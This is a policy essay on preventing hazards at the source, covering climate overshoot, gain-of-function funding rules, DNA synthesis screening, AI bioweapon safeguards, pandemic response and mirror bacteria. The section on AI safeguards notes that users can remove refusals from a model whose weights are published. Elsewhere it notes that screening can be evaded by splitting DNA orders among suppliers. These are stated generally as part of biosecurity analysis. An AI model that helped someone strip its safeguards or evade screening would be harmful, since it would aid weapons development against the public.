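In most experiments, thinking or reading about adaptation did not reduce people's support for cutting emissions. Evans, Milfont and Lawrence (2014) found that New Zealanders who had considered how their own area might adapt became more willing to reduce emissions, perhaps because the danger felt closer. Carrico and colleagues (2015) found no general loss of support among Americans who had read about adaptation, and Urban, Vačkářová and Badura (2021) found none in four countries.

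These experiments are reassuring about public opinion, but they record what people say shortly after reading a text. Ministers who must choose between a costly restriction and a building programme are in a different position. In Groningen, the government let gas production rise in the same year that it began strengthening houses. That is only one case, but it suggests looking for the effect among those who profit from the source of the hazard. In climate policy, lack of adaptation is currently the more obvious problem. Countries that receive a tenth of the funding they need for adaptation are unlikely to become complacent because of it.

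Plans to overshoot 1.5°C and bring temperatures back down later have revived the argument. In *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026), Climate Analytics, a research institute, criticises UNEP's overshoot report for barely mentioning a fossil fuel phase-out. The institute doesn't measure apathy, but its concern is reasonable because a promise to remove carbon dioxide in 2070 requires no action from today's governments.

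### When prevention comes late

Governments acted late on ozone too. Chlorine in the stratosphere peaked only around 2000, and the Antarctic ozone hole will have lasted most of a century by the time it closes. But sunlight slowly destroys CFCs, so the ozone layer recovers once people stop releasing them.

Carbon dioxide builds up for much longer. When net emissions reach zero, temperatures roughly stop rising, but they do not fall for centuries. Getting back to 1.5°C by 2100 would require removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air, or eight years of emissions at the current rate, and UNEP considers it uncertain whether this is possible. Even if temperatures fell, ice sheets would not regrow quickly and extinct species would not return.

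Delay also makes the cuts harder. Had countries begun in 2019, they could have stayed close to 1.5°C by cutting emissions 5 per cent a year. They would now need to cut 5.7 per cent a year for a decade, and warming would still peak higher. Cutting emissions remains worthwhile however late it starts. Every five years of emissions at the current level adds about 0.1°C to peak warming, so earlier cuts still reduce harm and make adaptation easier and cheaper, as Climate Centre reports from UNEP's work on overshoot. Governments that prevented too little at the source now have to pay for adaptation and carbon removal as well as the cuts they postponed.

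## Engineered pathogens

A pathogen multiplies on its own, so one infected laboratory worker or one deliberate release could in principle start a pandemic, whereas greenhouse gases do harm in proportion to how much people emit. But infections take weeks or months to spread around the world, and people can use that time to find the outbreak, slow it and make vaccines.

An engineered pathogen is a virus, bacterium or other microbe that people have altered or built from synthetic DNA. It can cause a pandemic only if someone makes it, it leaves the laboratory by accident or on purpose, and it spreads faster than health workers can contain it. Funding rules, laboratory safety, checks on DNA orders and safeguards on AI models are meant to prevent its creation or release, while monitoring, vaccines, masks and cleaner air can limit its spread afterwards. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall,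 McQuade and colleagues, 2026) also includes attribution, or identifying who was responsible, partly because attackers who expect investigators to find them may hold back.

### The H5N1 experiments and American funding rules

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that has killed about half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely passes from one person to another. In 2011 teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin produced versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. They wanted to know whether the virus could become a pandemic strain in nature. That December the US government's biosecurity advisory board asked *Science* and *Nature* to leave the details out of the teams' papers because somebody might use them to repeat the work. Flu researchers voluntarily paused such experiments in January 2012. The board changed its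 mind after seeing revised manuscripts, and both journals had published the papers by June.

Experiments that make a pathogen more transmissible, more harmful or able to infect new hosts became known as gain-of-function research. The next restriction came in October 2014, when the White House paused funding for such experiments on the influenza, SARS and MERS viruses after a series of mistakes in government laboratories. That summer, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had disclosed that dozens of its staff might have handled live anthrax and that one of its laboratories had shipped a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. Officials had also found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room near Washington. The White House lifted the pause in December 2017, when the health department began reviewing such projects case by case, but only a handful ever reached the reviewers.

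A stricter policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to write a replacement and to suspend funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. According to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), 40 projects were still on hold this September, about half of them on tuberculosis.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued in July, replaces earlier rules that relied on lists of pathogens and on individual review. It bans federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and that seeks, or has a substantial risk of producing, any of seven outcomes. These include making an agent more transmissible, undermining a vaccine, changing which hosts an agent infects and recreating an extinct pathogen. The ban also covers mirror organisms, against which few defences may work.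 An independent board will examine borderline projects, normally within 90 days. Researchers who break the rules can lose their grants and become ineligible for new ones for up to five years.

Universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees, and the 2025 suspensions continue until the new system is working. The ban does not cover privately funded research, which the government says it would need further legislation to include. It also does not cover most purely computational work, including the design of new biological agents on a computer, until somebody proposes to make one.

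### How dangerous and how useful the research is

Pathogens sometimes escape from laboratories. The flu strain that spread worldwide in 1977 was almost identical to strains from the early 1950s, so most researchers suspect it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. SARS escaped from several laboratories in Asia after the 2003 epidemic ended, and one escape in Beijing led to nine cases and a death. The origin of COVID-19 is still disputed. In 2025 a World Health Organization (WHO) advisory group judged that the available evidence favoured a spillover from animals, but it could not exclude a laboratory accident without data that China had not provided.

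Estimates of the risk from experiments like those on H5N1 differ enormously. In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity researcher Tom Inglesby estimated from American records that about two infections occur per 1,000 laboratory-years. They put the chance that one infection with a transmissible new flu would spread widely at 5 to 60 per cent. Together these figures give each laboratory roughly a 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a pandemic each year. Fouchier replied that his own laboratory, with its additional precautions, would cause a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years.

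The two figures differ by a factor of more than three million. Fouchier reached his largely by multiplying the risk reductions he credited to successive precautions, which is valid only if the precautions fail independently, as the safeguards at Bhopal did not. Lipsitch and Inglesby relied on only four recorded infections, in laboratories of varying quality, so their figure may be too high for a well-run laboratory. But even if each laboratory had a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a pandemic that would kill 10 million people, the expected toll would be ten deaths per laboratory per year, a large risk to impose on the public for one line of research.

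Virologists argue that health agencies can learn from the experiments which changes to look for in wild viruses. The CDC considers known markers of this kind when it ranks flu strains for vaccine preparation. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the government should spend money on safer facilities and training instead of prohibiting research that helps detect, prevent and treat disease (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*). *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (Martonicz, 2026) reports similar warnings from infectious disease specialists.

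There is little evidence that the most dangerous experiments bring benefits. A virus may gain the same ability through different genetic changes, and monitoring of wild birds and farm animals is patchy, so knowing one set of changes gives limited warning. Researchers designed the main COVID-19 vaccines using studies of the shape of coronavirus proteins, which required no enhanced virus. The evidence of benefits is much stronger for more ordinary work. Researchers adapt viruses to mice to test drugs and vaccines, and a ban on changing which hosts an agent can infect might stop some of this work.

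虎嗅网 reports that even Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter control, thinks the July policy could be too lax or too strict. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, and some of the suspended work concerned antibodies. A narrow ban on creating strains that could cause a pandemic would prevent most of the danger with little harm to medicine. The American ban is wider, and how much useful research it stops will depend on how the new board interprets "significant negative societal consequences".

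### Screening DNA orders

People without access to a laboratory's pathogens might try to build one from synthetic DNA. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), from the Washington think tank IFP, compares more than 200 points at which governments could intervene and rates DNA orders as the most promising. Nearly every route to an engineered pathogen requires ordering DNA, and the orders show who is buying what. Only about 200 companies worldwide make DNA of gene length, around 70 per cent of them in the United States, China and the EU. The cost of the genetic material for a small virus has fallen more than 300-fold since 2002.

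A company that screens orders uses software to compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and its staff check that the customer is genuine and has a legitimate use for it. Comparing sequences is cheap. Checking customers has been the main expense, though IFP cites a study in which AI assistance cut the cost from $14.04 to $1.18 per customer. Many large suppliers have screened voluntarily for over a decade. Suppliers that don't screen can charge less, and they bear almost none of the cost of a pandemic.

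On 5 November 2026 the White House made screening of DNA orders compulsory for part of the market. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone with federal life-science funding will have to buy from certified suppliers. Suppliers must screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for eight years. New benchtop machines, which make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, must not run any job that approved screening software has not cleared. An institution that violates the policy can lose its funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

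The policy does not cover privately funded buyers or machines already in use. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a summary of a *Science* news story, quotes Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who welcomes the policy but points out that an attacker could divide purchases among suppliers so that none would see the whole. The standards agency NIST must write the detailed rules and test the software, but it is not guaranteed enough money to do so.

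Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, compare the rules in several jurisdictions. None of these jurisdictions yet requires every supplier to screen, and *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* confirms that no binding global standard requires it either. The table adds France's position, from *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*, and Britain's recent plans, from Berita Harian's *Britain perketat kawalan AI elak senjata biologi* (2026).

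| | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| United States | Compulsory for purchases by recipients of federal life-science funding; two bills would cover all suppliers |
| California | A statute covers purchases by public universities |
| European Union | Proposed law for all suppliers, with fines of up to 5 per cent of worldwide revenue; adoption expected in 2027 |
| United Kingdom | Voluntary guidance since 2024; tighter controls planned |
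| France | Controls on synthetic DNA from listed microbes, but no guidance on screening |
| New Zealand | A bill to require screening has stalled |
| China | No national rule; some large suppliers screen voluntarily |

American rules will affect suppliers elsewhere. The United States buys 30 to 40 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA, and IFP spoke to a German company that adopted better screening so it could sell to American grant holders.

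### How well screening works

Suppliers do well in formal tests. NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences* describes a monthly test of 1,000 sequences, 200 of them known to be dangerous and 200 known to be harmless. As of July 2026, the median supplier flagged 96.75 per cent of the dangerous ones, missing six or seven. But the companies know they are taking a test, and those that do not screen have little reason to enter. NIST is still preparing a benchmark for the shortest sequences the new policy covers.

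Screening performed less well in a more realistic trial, in which NIST placed twelve orders for viral fragments, including smallpox sequence, that it needed for diagnostic tests. Suppliers made further enquiries about nine of the orders and filled the other three without follow-up, because they did not screen, judged the sequence safe or recognised NIST as a legitimate buyer. Because a government laboratory is easy to approve, the trial does not show how many suppliers would have refused an impostor. According to IFP, a 2025 study in which many suppliers shipped hazardous sequences was strongly criticised for its methods, but later unpublished tests supported the general finding that determined buyers can get past screening.

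IFP wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen by 2030, and estimates from its modelling that coverage does little good until it passes 50 or 60 per cent. The target is sensible but insufficient by itself. If 80 per cent of suppliers screen, each of those catches 90 per cent of dangerous orders, and an attacker picks suppliers at random, the first order fails 72 per cent of the time. If refusals have no consequences for the attacker, at least one of three orders succeeds 63 per cent of the time. If the first refusal leads to an arrest, the chance of success stays at 28 per cent.

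Reporting refused orders to the police therefore matters as much as detecting them. IFP illustrates this with car theft, which fell sharply in American cities where fewer than 2 per cent of cars carried a hidden tracking device. The comparison is a little optimistic, because a professional thief runs the risk with every car he steals, while a terrorist may need to succeed only once.

Screening is still cheap enough to be worthwhile. In a British analysis cited by IFP, it returns £3.50 in benefits for every £1 spent, or a net £150 million a year, which implies a yearly cost of about £60 million. The benefits depend on a guess at how often somebody would otherwise cause a pandemic, but the cost is small for an economy of Britain's size. Industry support also helps. GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) carries an open letter in which researchers,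 technologists and former officials ask for a legal requirement.

### Safeguards on AI models

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to develop biological weapons. Anthropic did so for Claude Opus 4 that May, and OpenAI for its ChatGPT agent in July. The companies train models to refuse dangerous requests, run separate software that blocks harmful answers, and close the accounts of people who keep making such requests. Some also restrict who may use their most capable models.

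How much these safeguards prevent depends on how much the models would otherwise help. In a randomised trial in the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted a series of harmless laboratory tasks. Of those with AI models, 5.2 per cent completed the central tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group with AI did somewhat better on most individual tasks. Lack of practical skill was evidently still a barrier then, but models have improved so much since that the result is poor evidence of how much they help now.

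The safeguards also work only while the company runs the model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, users can remove its refusals and nobody can recall the copies. DNA screening would still be an obstacle to such a user making a physical pathogen, so it becomes more valuable as AI improves.

### Time to respond

If infections double every five days, health workers who discover an outbreak 30 days earlier might face 100 infections instead of 6,400, when isolating patients and tracing their contacts would be hopeless. A common target, 7-1-7, gives countries seven days to detect an outbreak, one day to notify the authorities and seven days to complete the first response. In a 2023 study of 41 outbreaks in five countries, 54 per cent met the detection target and only 27 per cent met all three.

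Doctors may miss a new disease because its first symptoms look like flu. Laboratories can detect a pathogen nobody was looking for by sequencing all the genetic material in samples from patients or sewage. This is expensive when few people are infected, because very little of the material comes from the pathogen. The Cabinet Office's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026) sets out a new British approach to such monitoring.

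The first COVID-19 vaccine was authorised 326 days after the virus's genome was published, and governments have since adopted a target of 100 days. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which leads the effort, sought $3.5 billion for 2022 to 2026, partly to develop prototype vaccines for known families of viruses. Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that a COVID-19 vaccine within 100 days could have prevented a further 8.3 million deaths.

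That estimate assumes that factories and clinics would also have been ready. The 100 days end when a vaccine is authorised, but IFP notes that poor countries waited more than two years for adequate supplies of COVID-19 vaccine. Political support can also disappear. In August 2025 the US health department cancelled 22 projects, worth nearly $500 million, on mRNA vaccines, which are the fastest kind to design. The government was restricting research at the source while giving up part of its protection against an outbreak.

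### Masks and indoor air

Protective equipment can work from the first day of an outbreak if people already have it. An N95 respirator filters out at least 95 per cent of the particles that are hardest to catch, but its protection in practice depends on whether it fits and whether people wear it. In a trial with more than 340,000 adults in Bangladesh, promoting masks raised their use from 13 to 42 per cent. In villages that received surgical masks, confirmed symptomatic COVID-19 fell by 11 per cent. Because only some people wore the masks, and surgical masks protect less than respirators, this result is weak evidence of how well a well-fitted respirator would protect a nurse during a deadly epidemic.

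Governments would mainly need to protect the people who keep hospitals, power and food supplies going. At an assumed price of $30 each, reusable respirators for 50 million American essential workers would cost $1.5 billion, less than half of CEPI's five-year budget. The government would also have to pay for replacement filters, storage and training.

Cleaner indoor air protects people without requiring them to do anything. The CDC recommends ventilation or filtering equivalent to at least five air changes an hour. In a room where the air mixes well, this removes 99 per cent of the particles already in the air in about 55 minutes, compared with more than four and a half hours at one air change an hour. A portable filter for a classroom costs a few hundred dollars. Ultraviolet lamps near the ceiling can provide similar protection by disabling microbes.

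Ultraviolet lamps that disinfect air have had mixed results. In a hospital in Lima, researchers piped air from a tuberculosis ward to guinea pigs, and the lamps cut the proportion that became infected from 35 to 9.5 per cent. A later trial in Australian care homes found no clear effect on its main measure of respiratory infections, perhaps because residents also caught them at close range or in rooms without lamps. Clean air is therefore likely to slow an epidemic without stopping it. That would still give vaccine makers more time, and schools and offices would also have fewer ordinary infections every winter.

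The same is true of most pandemic defences. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, another expert quoted by 王, thinks DNA screening is necessary but wants more money for vaccines and hospitals, whether the next pandemic is natural or not. Since natural pandemics will keep happening, these investments can pay for themselves even if nobody releases an engineered pathogen.

### The WHO Pandemic Agreement

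International negotiators have focused on sharing these defences. The World Health Assembly adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, and WHO describes it as legally binding. It includes provisions for countries to manage biological risks in their laboratories, but most of it concerns surveillance, health systems and access to medical products.

The central bargain is in an unfinished annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing. Countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and receive a fair share of the resulting products in return. Under the main text, participating manufacturers are to offer WHO 20 per cent of their vaccines, treatments and tests during a pandemic, at least half of that as a donation. Poorer countries insist on these terms because they shared samples in past outbreaks and then had to wait for the vaccines.

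Governments missed their original deadline of May 2026 for the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing (PABS). Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026) reported that in September they were still discussing which pathogens the annex should cover, whether to exclude influenza, and which laboratories and databases could take part. News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026) reported considerable progress on both access and benefits after two more weeks of talks in November. The target is now May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

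Countries cannot sign the agreement until they have adopted the annex, and 60 must then ratify the agreement before it takes effect. The United States has stayed out of the talks since early 2025. For now, no treaty guarantees vaccines to a country that discovers an outbreak and shares its samples.

### Attacks that overwhelm the defences

Natural outbreaks usually begin in one place, and nobody plans them. Attackers could start several at once and plan them to be hard to contain. If a health service has an 80 per cent chance of containing one outbreak, it has only a 33 per cent chance of containing all five of five independent outbreaks. In practice the chance would be lower, because the same experts and supplies would have to cover all five.

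A long incubation period leaves less time to respond to an outbreak. If infections double every five days and people pass the disease on for ten days before feeling ill, infections will have quadrupled before the first patient sees a doctor. If people pass it on for 40 days without symptoms, infections will have grown 256-fold. HIV, which can take a decade to make people seriously ill, had spread for many years before American doctors described AIDS in 1981. Sequencing of sewage or blood would help most here, because it can detect a pathogen before anyone has symptoms.

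People who design a pathogen might also try to make it evade existing vaccines, drugs or tests. Filters, respirators and ventilation are harder to evade because they act on airborne particles regardless of which microbe the particles carry. Governments worried about deliberate attacks therefore have reason to favour these measures over stockpiles aimed at particular diseases, although the measures do not protect against infections that spread by other routes.

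### Accident and malice

Measures at the source mostly address either accidents or attacks, while measures after a release help with both.

| | Against accidents | Against attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on funding dangerous experiments | Strong in the laboratories it covers | Leaves fewer dangerous strains to steal and fewer methods to copy |
| Laboratory safety rules | Strong | Some effect on insiders, through control of access |
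| DNA screening | Little, because legitimate laboratories pass the checks | The main barrier for outsiders |
| AI safeguards | Little | Useful against novices |
| Detection and vaccines | Strong if the outbreak starts in one place | Weaker against several releases or a pathogen designed to resist them |
| Respirators and clean air | Useful | Almost as useful |

Laboratory accidents are the easier problem to control at the source because laboratories have known locations, staff who do not want to fall ill and, in most cases, a public funder. The most promising recent step may be a draft policy from the National Institutes of Health that would extend its safety rules from genetically modified material to all biohazards. NIH (2026) took comments on the draft until October. The policy would cover careless handling of natural viruses, which a ban on a few experiments does not address.

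A funding ban affects attackers only indirectly, because they do not apply for grants. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese sect that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had earlier tried and failed to kill people with anthrax and botulinum toxin, even though it had money and some trained scientists. DNA screening and AI safeguards are meant to stop such groups from succeeding as the technology becomes easier to use.

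Laboratory insiders already have access to dangerous pathogens, so they can carry out an attack without ordering DNA or getting help from a chatbot. The FBI concluded that a scientist at an army laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001, though he was never tried and some scientists doubt the finding. Background checks, two-person rules and fewer laboratories holding dangerous strains would reduce the risk of both insider attacks and accidents.

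None of the at-source measures in the table would stop a government that wanted a biological weapon. The Biological Weapons Convention has banned such weapons since 1975 but has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a vast secret programme after joining it. Against a state, a country has to rely mainly on deterrence, intelligence and its ability to prevent infection.

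## Mirror bacteria

Vaccines, respirators and clean air would give people some protection against an engineered virus. People might have far less protection against mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes whose molecules are mirror images of those in all known life. No one has made mirror bacteria, and many scientists who could help make them now argue that no one should. These scientists expect no adequate defence, so they rely almost entirely on prevention at the source.

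### Left- and right-handed molecules

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands, and cannot be rotated to match. Chemists call this property chirality, or handedness. Living things mostly use only one form of each molecule. Their proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and their DNA contains right-handed sugars. There are a few exceptions, such as some right-handed amino acids in bacterial cell walls.

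Enzymes, antibodies and many drugs work by fitting the shape of another molecule, so they often fail on its mirror image. The American Society for Microbiology's *Mirror Bacteria* explains that mirror molecules could make longer-lasting medicines, because the body's enzymes quickly break down many natural molecules but not their mirror versions.

Unlike a mirror drug, a mirror bacterium could multiply. With all its parts reversed, it would work internally just as an ordinary bacterium does, and only its interactions with other forms of life would change.

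Early enthusiasts thought mirror organisms would be safe. According to *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*, George Church and Ed Regis suggested in their book *Regenesis* that these organisms would be cut off from other life, so industry could use them without fear of infection. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* (2025), a briefing for the US Congress, reports that the National Science Foundation awarded nearly $4 million in 2019 to two university teams that hoped to build mirror cells.

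### The warning of December 2024

Church later joined 37 other scientists in a public warning. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science*, concluded that nobody should create mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that they would be safe. A technical report of about 300 pages accompanied the article. Two of the signatories recalled in Think Global Health that some of the group had spent years working towards the technology.

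Researchers thought mirror bacteria were 10 to 30 years away. Biologists cannot yet build even an ordinary living cell from non-living parts. The technical report estimated that making a mirror organism within a decade would take an effort like the Human Genome Project, which cost nearly $3.8 billion over about 13 years. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* estimates a cost of about half a billion dollars for the 10-to-30-year timeline. *The story of mirror life* (2025) puts the upper limit at 50 years. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) still gave 10 to 30 years in November 2026. The Congressional Research Service points out that AI design tools could lower the technical hurdles, which is a reason to take the shorter estimates seriously.

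### Food, predators and immunity

Mirror bacteria would spread only where they multiplied faster than they died. For example, a population that grew by 20 per cent a day and lost 10 per cent a day would double about once a week. If poor food cut its growth to 8 per cent, it would die out. The danger therefore depends on how well mirror bacteria would feed and how often something would kill them, neither of which anyone has measured.

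Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, review the evidence on whether mirror bacteria could feed and survive in nature. They would probably grow slowly, because most natural sugars would have the wrong handedness. But some nutrients have no handedness, and ordinary *E. coli* can live on several of them at concentrations found in soil, fresh water and the body. How mirror bacteria would cope with the many wrong-handed substances around them is less certain. The limited research on ordinary bacteria has found mirror molecules toxic only above natural concentrations.

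Being mirrored would probably reduce a bacterium's death rate much more than its growth rate. Viruses, the most common killers of bacteria, could not reproduce in a mirror cell because its machinery could not read their genes. Single-celled predators could swallow mirror bacteria but would struggle to digest them. In one experiment, researchers could still detect a strand of mirror DNA in pond water after a year, whereas ordinary DNA lasted only a day. This is good evidence that natural enzymes do not break down mirror molecules, but weaker evidence about the survival of whole cells, which can also die of heat or drought.

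The human immune system would face a similar problem. Its first line of defence recognises bacteria by the shape of their molecules and then alerts the cells that produce antibodies. Antibodies could in principle attach to mirror bacteria, but those cells might never receive the alert. Immune cells would also have to cut up mirror proteins and display the pieces, which they probably could not do well.

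The closest human evidence comes from two kinds of inherited immune disorder. One disables many of the sensors that recognise bacteria, and the other prevents immune cells from displaying pieces of bacteria. Both kill at least 40 per cent of patients despite aggressive treatment. Cooper and Sweere expect mirror bacteria to get past more defences than either disorder removes. But those patients face ordinary germs, many well adapted to invading human tissue, and the tools such germs use to invade would probably not work in mirror form. Some defences also work regardless of handedness, though nobody knows whether they would be enough. For example, immune cells can swallow latex beads and asbestos fibres, and they attack what they swallow with reactive chemicals.

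Animals and plants also recognise germs by molecular shape, so the technical report describes a risk to whole ecosystems. Hanks quotes its warning that mirror bacteria might drive vulnerable species to extinction, and that losing species on which many others depend could severely disrupt ecosystems.

### Treatment, containment and clean-up

Existing medicine would be of some use against mirror bacteria. Two families of antibiotics, fluoroquinolones and sulphonamides, should kill them, and chemists could make mirror versions of others. Some vaccines might work too, though not mRNA vaccines, because human cells would use the mRNA to make proteins of the ordinary handedness. Filters and respirators would catch the bacteria.

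Cooper and Sweere nevertheless consider these countermeasures inadequate. Antibiotics usually need the immune system's help to clear an infection, and patients with very weak immunity can die despite powerful drugs. Their concern is reasonable, but it assumes that immunity would fail almost completely. If it failed only partly, antibiotics might save many people who received them in time.

There is a stronger case that mirror bacteria could not be cleared from the environment. Nobody could keep every forest, river and herd supplied with antibiotics. Scientists might make viruses that attack mirror bacteria, but like predators that eat only one kind of prey, the viruses would die back as the bacteria became scarce, and some bacteria would usually survive. The viruses might clear a small, enclosed area, but across a continent a few surviving bacteria could start the spread again. This reasoning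 comes from general ecology and does not depend on the details of human immunity.

If one release of mirror bacteria could not be undone, containment would have to be nearly perfect. Cooper and Sweere cite a count of roughly 70 human-caused exposures to high-risk pathogens between 1975 and 2016, most of them accidental, and the true number is probably higher. If 20 laboratories worked with mirror bacteria for 50 years, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of an escape per year, the chance of at least one escape would be 63 per cent. Even if only one escape in ten led to a lasting population outside the laboratory, the chance of this happening at least once would be almost 10 per cent. Researchers could make their bacteria dependent on an artificial nutrient, which should help against accidents, but other people could later make bacteria without that safeguard.

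Some preparation may still be worthwhile. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards* proposes a test that uses light to detect mirror organisms, which could help if a release were still confined to one building. In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (2026), Kalra, Crawford and colleagues at the policy institute RAND want governments to treat countermeasures as "constrained contingencies". They worry that somebody might make mirror bacteria because they believed the risks were controllable or the bacteria could be used as a weapon. A large stock of vaccines could make a country more likely to believe this, and its rivals more likely to suspect that it does. Work to reduce vulnerability might therefore weaken countries' restraint about making mirror bacteria.

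### How far the evidence goes

Michael Kay, a biochemist who signed the warning, said in a statement quoted by IFLScience that there was not enough information to estimate the risk definitively. The most direct experiment would require making a mirror bacterium, which the signatories want to prevent. Researchers can partly get around this by giving an ordinary bacterium only mirror nutrients. It then faces the same difficulty feeding as a mirror bacterium would in the natural world, but poses no comparable danger.

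Specialists disagreed widely at a September 2025 workshop in Washington, summarised in the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). Karl Thompson said that significant evidence for assessing the threat was lacking. Nicholas Adams and Lynn Rothschild cautioned against judging a new organism's chances by the species alive today, because the fossil record is full of organisms that failed. Douglas Cameron noted that some substances cells produce are harmful in their mirror-image form. The Congressional Research Service also mentions researchers who question raising alarms so long before anyone has shown that the technology is feasible or dangerous.

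The supporting literature is less independent than it appears. Cooper signed the 2024 warning, and Sweere works for the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit organisation set up to continue the discussion. Matthew Nicotra signed the warning and co-wrote both the RAND strategy and the policymaker's guide. The fund also requested the Washington workshop, although the workshop included critics. These connections don't make the biology wrong, but agreement among these publications should count for less than agreement among the same number from separate groups.

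The warning is most convincing about viruses, predators and clean-up, and less so about how deadly infections would be. The critics have shown that catastrophe is uncertain, but not that it is very unlikely.

### Meetings, statements and rules

The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* lists meetings or talks at the Institut Pasteur in Paris, the University of Manchester and the National Academies. Alta Charo, a specialist in law and bioethics, told the Washington workshop that UNESCO's bioethics committee was calling for a precautionary moratorium on creating mirror cells, at least in a draft report. UNESCO would have no means of enforcing a moratorium.

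In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board published *Mirror Life*, a brief that rated the risks of mirror molecules as low and those of self-replicating mirror life as extraordinarily high. The brief, which like the academies' workshop is not binding, proposes multilateral action, such as a global forum to define "red lines" before anyone can cross them.

The US federal funding ban of July 2026, which is binding and includes mirror organisms, is the clearest commitment from a funder. It does not apply to laboratories that take no federal money, in the United States or abroad. The Biological Weapons Convention covers microbes made as weapons, whatever their origin, but it would not stop a scientist from making mirror bacteria for a peaceful purpose.

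### Where to draw the line

Adamala and colleagues want research on mirror drugs and ordinary synthetic cells to continue. Governments should also consider controls on some technologies that lead towards mirror life, according to slides shown at the National Academies. How much useful research would be lost depends largely on how early in the development of mirror life those controls apply.

One possible stopping point is a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. At the workshop, Andrew Ellington suggested creating one might be a red line. Others thought serious technical obstacles might remain even after a mirror ribosome was made.

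| Where research would stop | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A living mirror cell | Leaves work on mirror drugs alone | Little time to react if the last steps prove easy |
| A mirror ribosome | An earlier, recognisable milestone | Could block a useful way of making mirror proteins |
| All mirror molecules | The widest safety margin | Would end medical research that poses few risks |

Researchers more open to mirror life emphasise the benefits that a broad ban would sacrifice. *Mirror life at the crossroads*, a report on symposia in Japan, describes hopes for new drugs, antibodies that enzymes cannot break down, and materials such as mirror silk. Some speakers thought making a mirror organism would speed up this work. But these products are molecules, and chemists can already make many mirror molecules without a mirror cell. The benefits are therefore a good argument against banning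 mirror chemistry, but a much weaker one for making mirror bacteria.

Careless definitions could blur that difference. Charo recalled that some bans on human cloning in the 1990s also covered laboratory work unrelated to producing a child. She added that a moratorium with no criteria for ending it is really a prohibition. Adamala and colleagues are open to this criticism because "compelling evidence" is a vague criterion. Regulators could address it by naming the experiments that would change their minds, starting with safe ones on nutrients, predators and immune cells.

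A sensible arrangement would prohibit making living mirror cells now and require an international review before anyone makes a mirror ribosome. It would not restrict mirror drugs. The review might delay some useful research, but it would give governments time to find out how many obstacles remain.

### Acting without an accident

Governments usually regulate a hazard after it has hurt somebody. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) gives nuclear weapons as an example. When six countries proposed a UN commission on atomic energy in January 1946, the United States had already bombed two cities, and many governments wanted to keep the option of having such weapons. Later treaties limited the spread of these weapons but did not prevent it.

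If governments wait for an accident with mirror bacteria before they act, the bacteria could already be impossible to contain. Kalra and colleagues add that governments cannot count on tightening the rules gradually either, because there are few reliable signs that somebody is close to creating such bacteria. Yet without victims or a visible product, legislators have little reason to spend time on the problem, and scientists can reasonably ask why a speculative danger should limit their work.

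No company sells anything made by mirror bacteria, so not creating them would sacrifice little existing income. By contrast, the Netherlands earned hundreds of billions of euros from the Groningen gas field, and most of the world's energy still comes from fossil fuels. Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that no research group is known to be working on a mirror organism, although Kalra and colleagues say that some laboratories have stated it as a goal.

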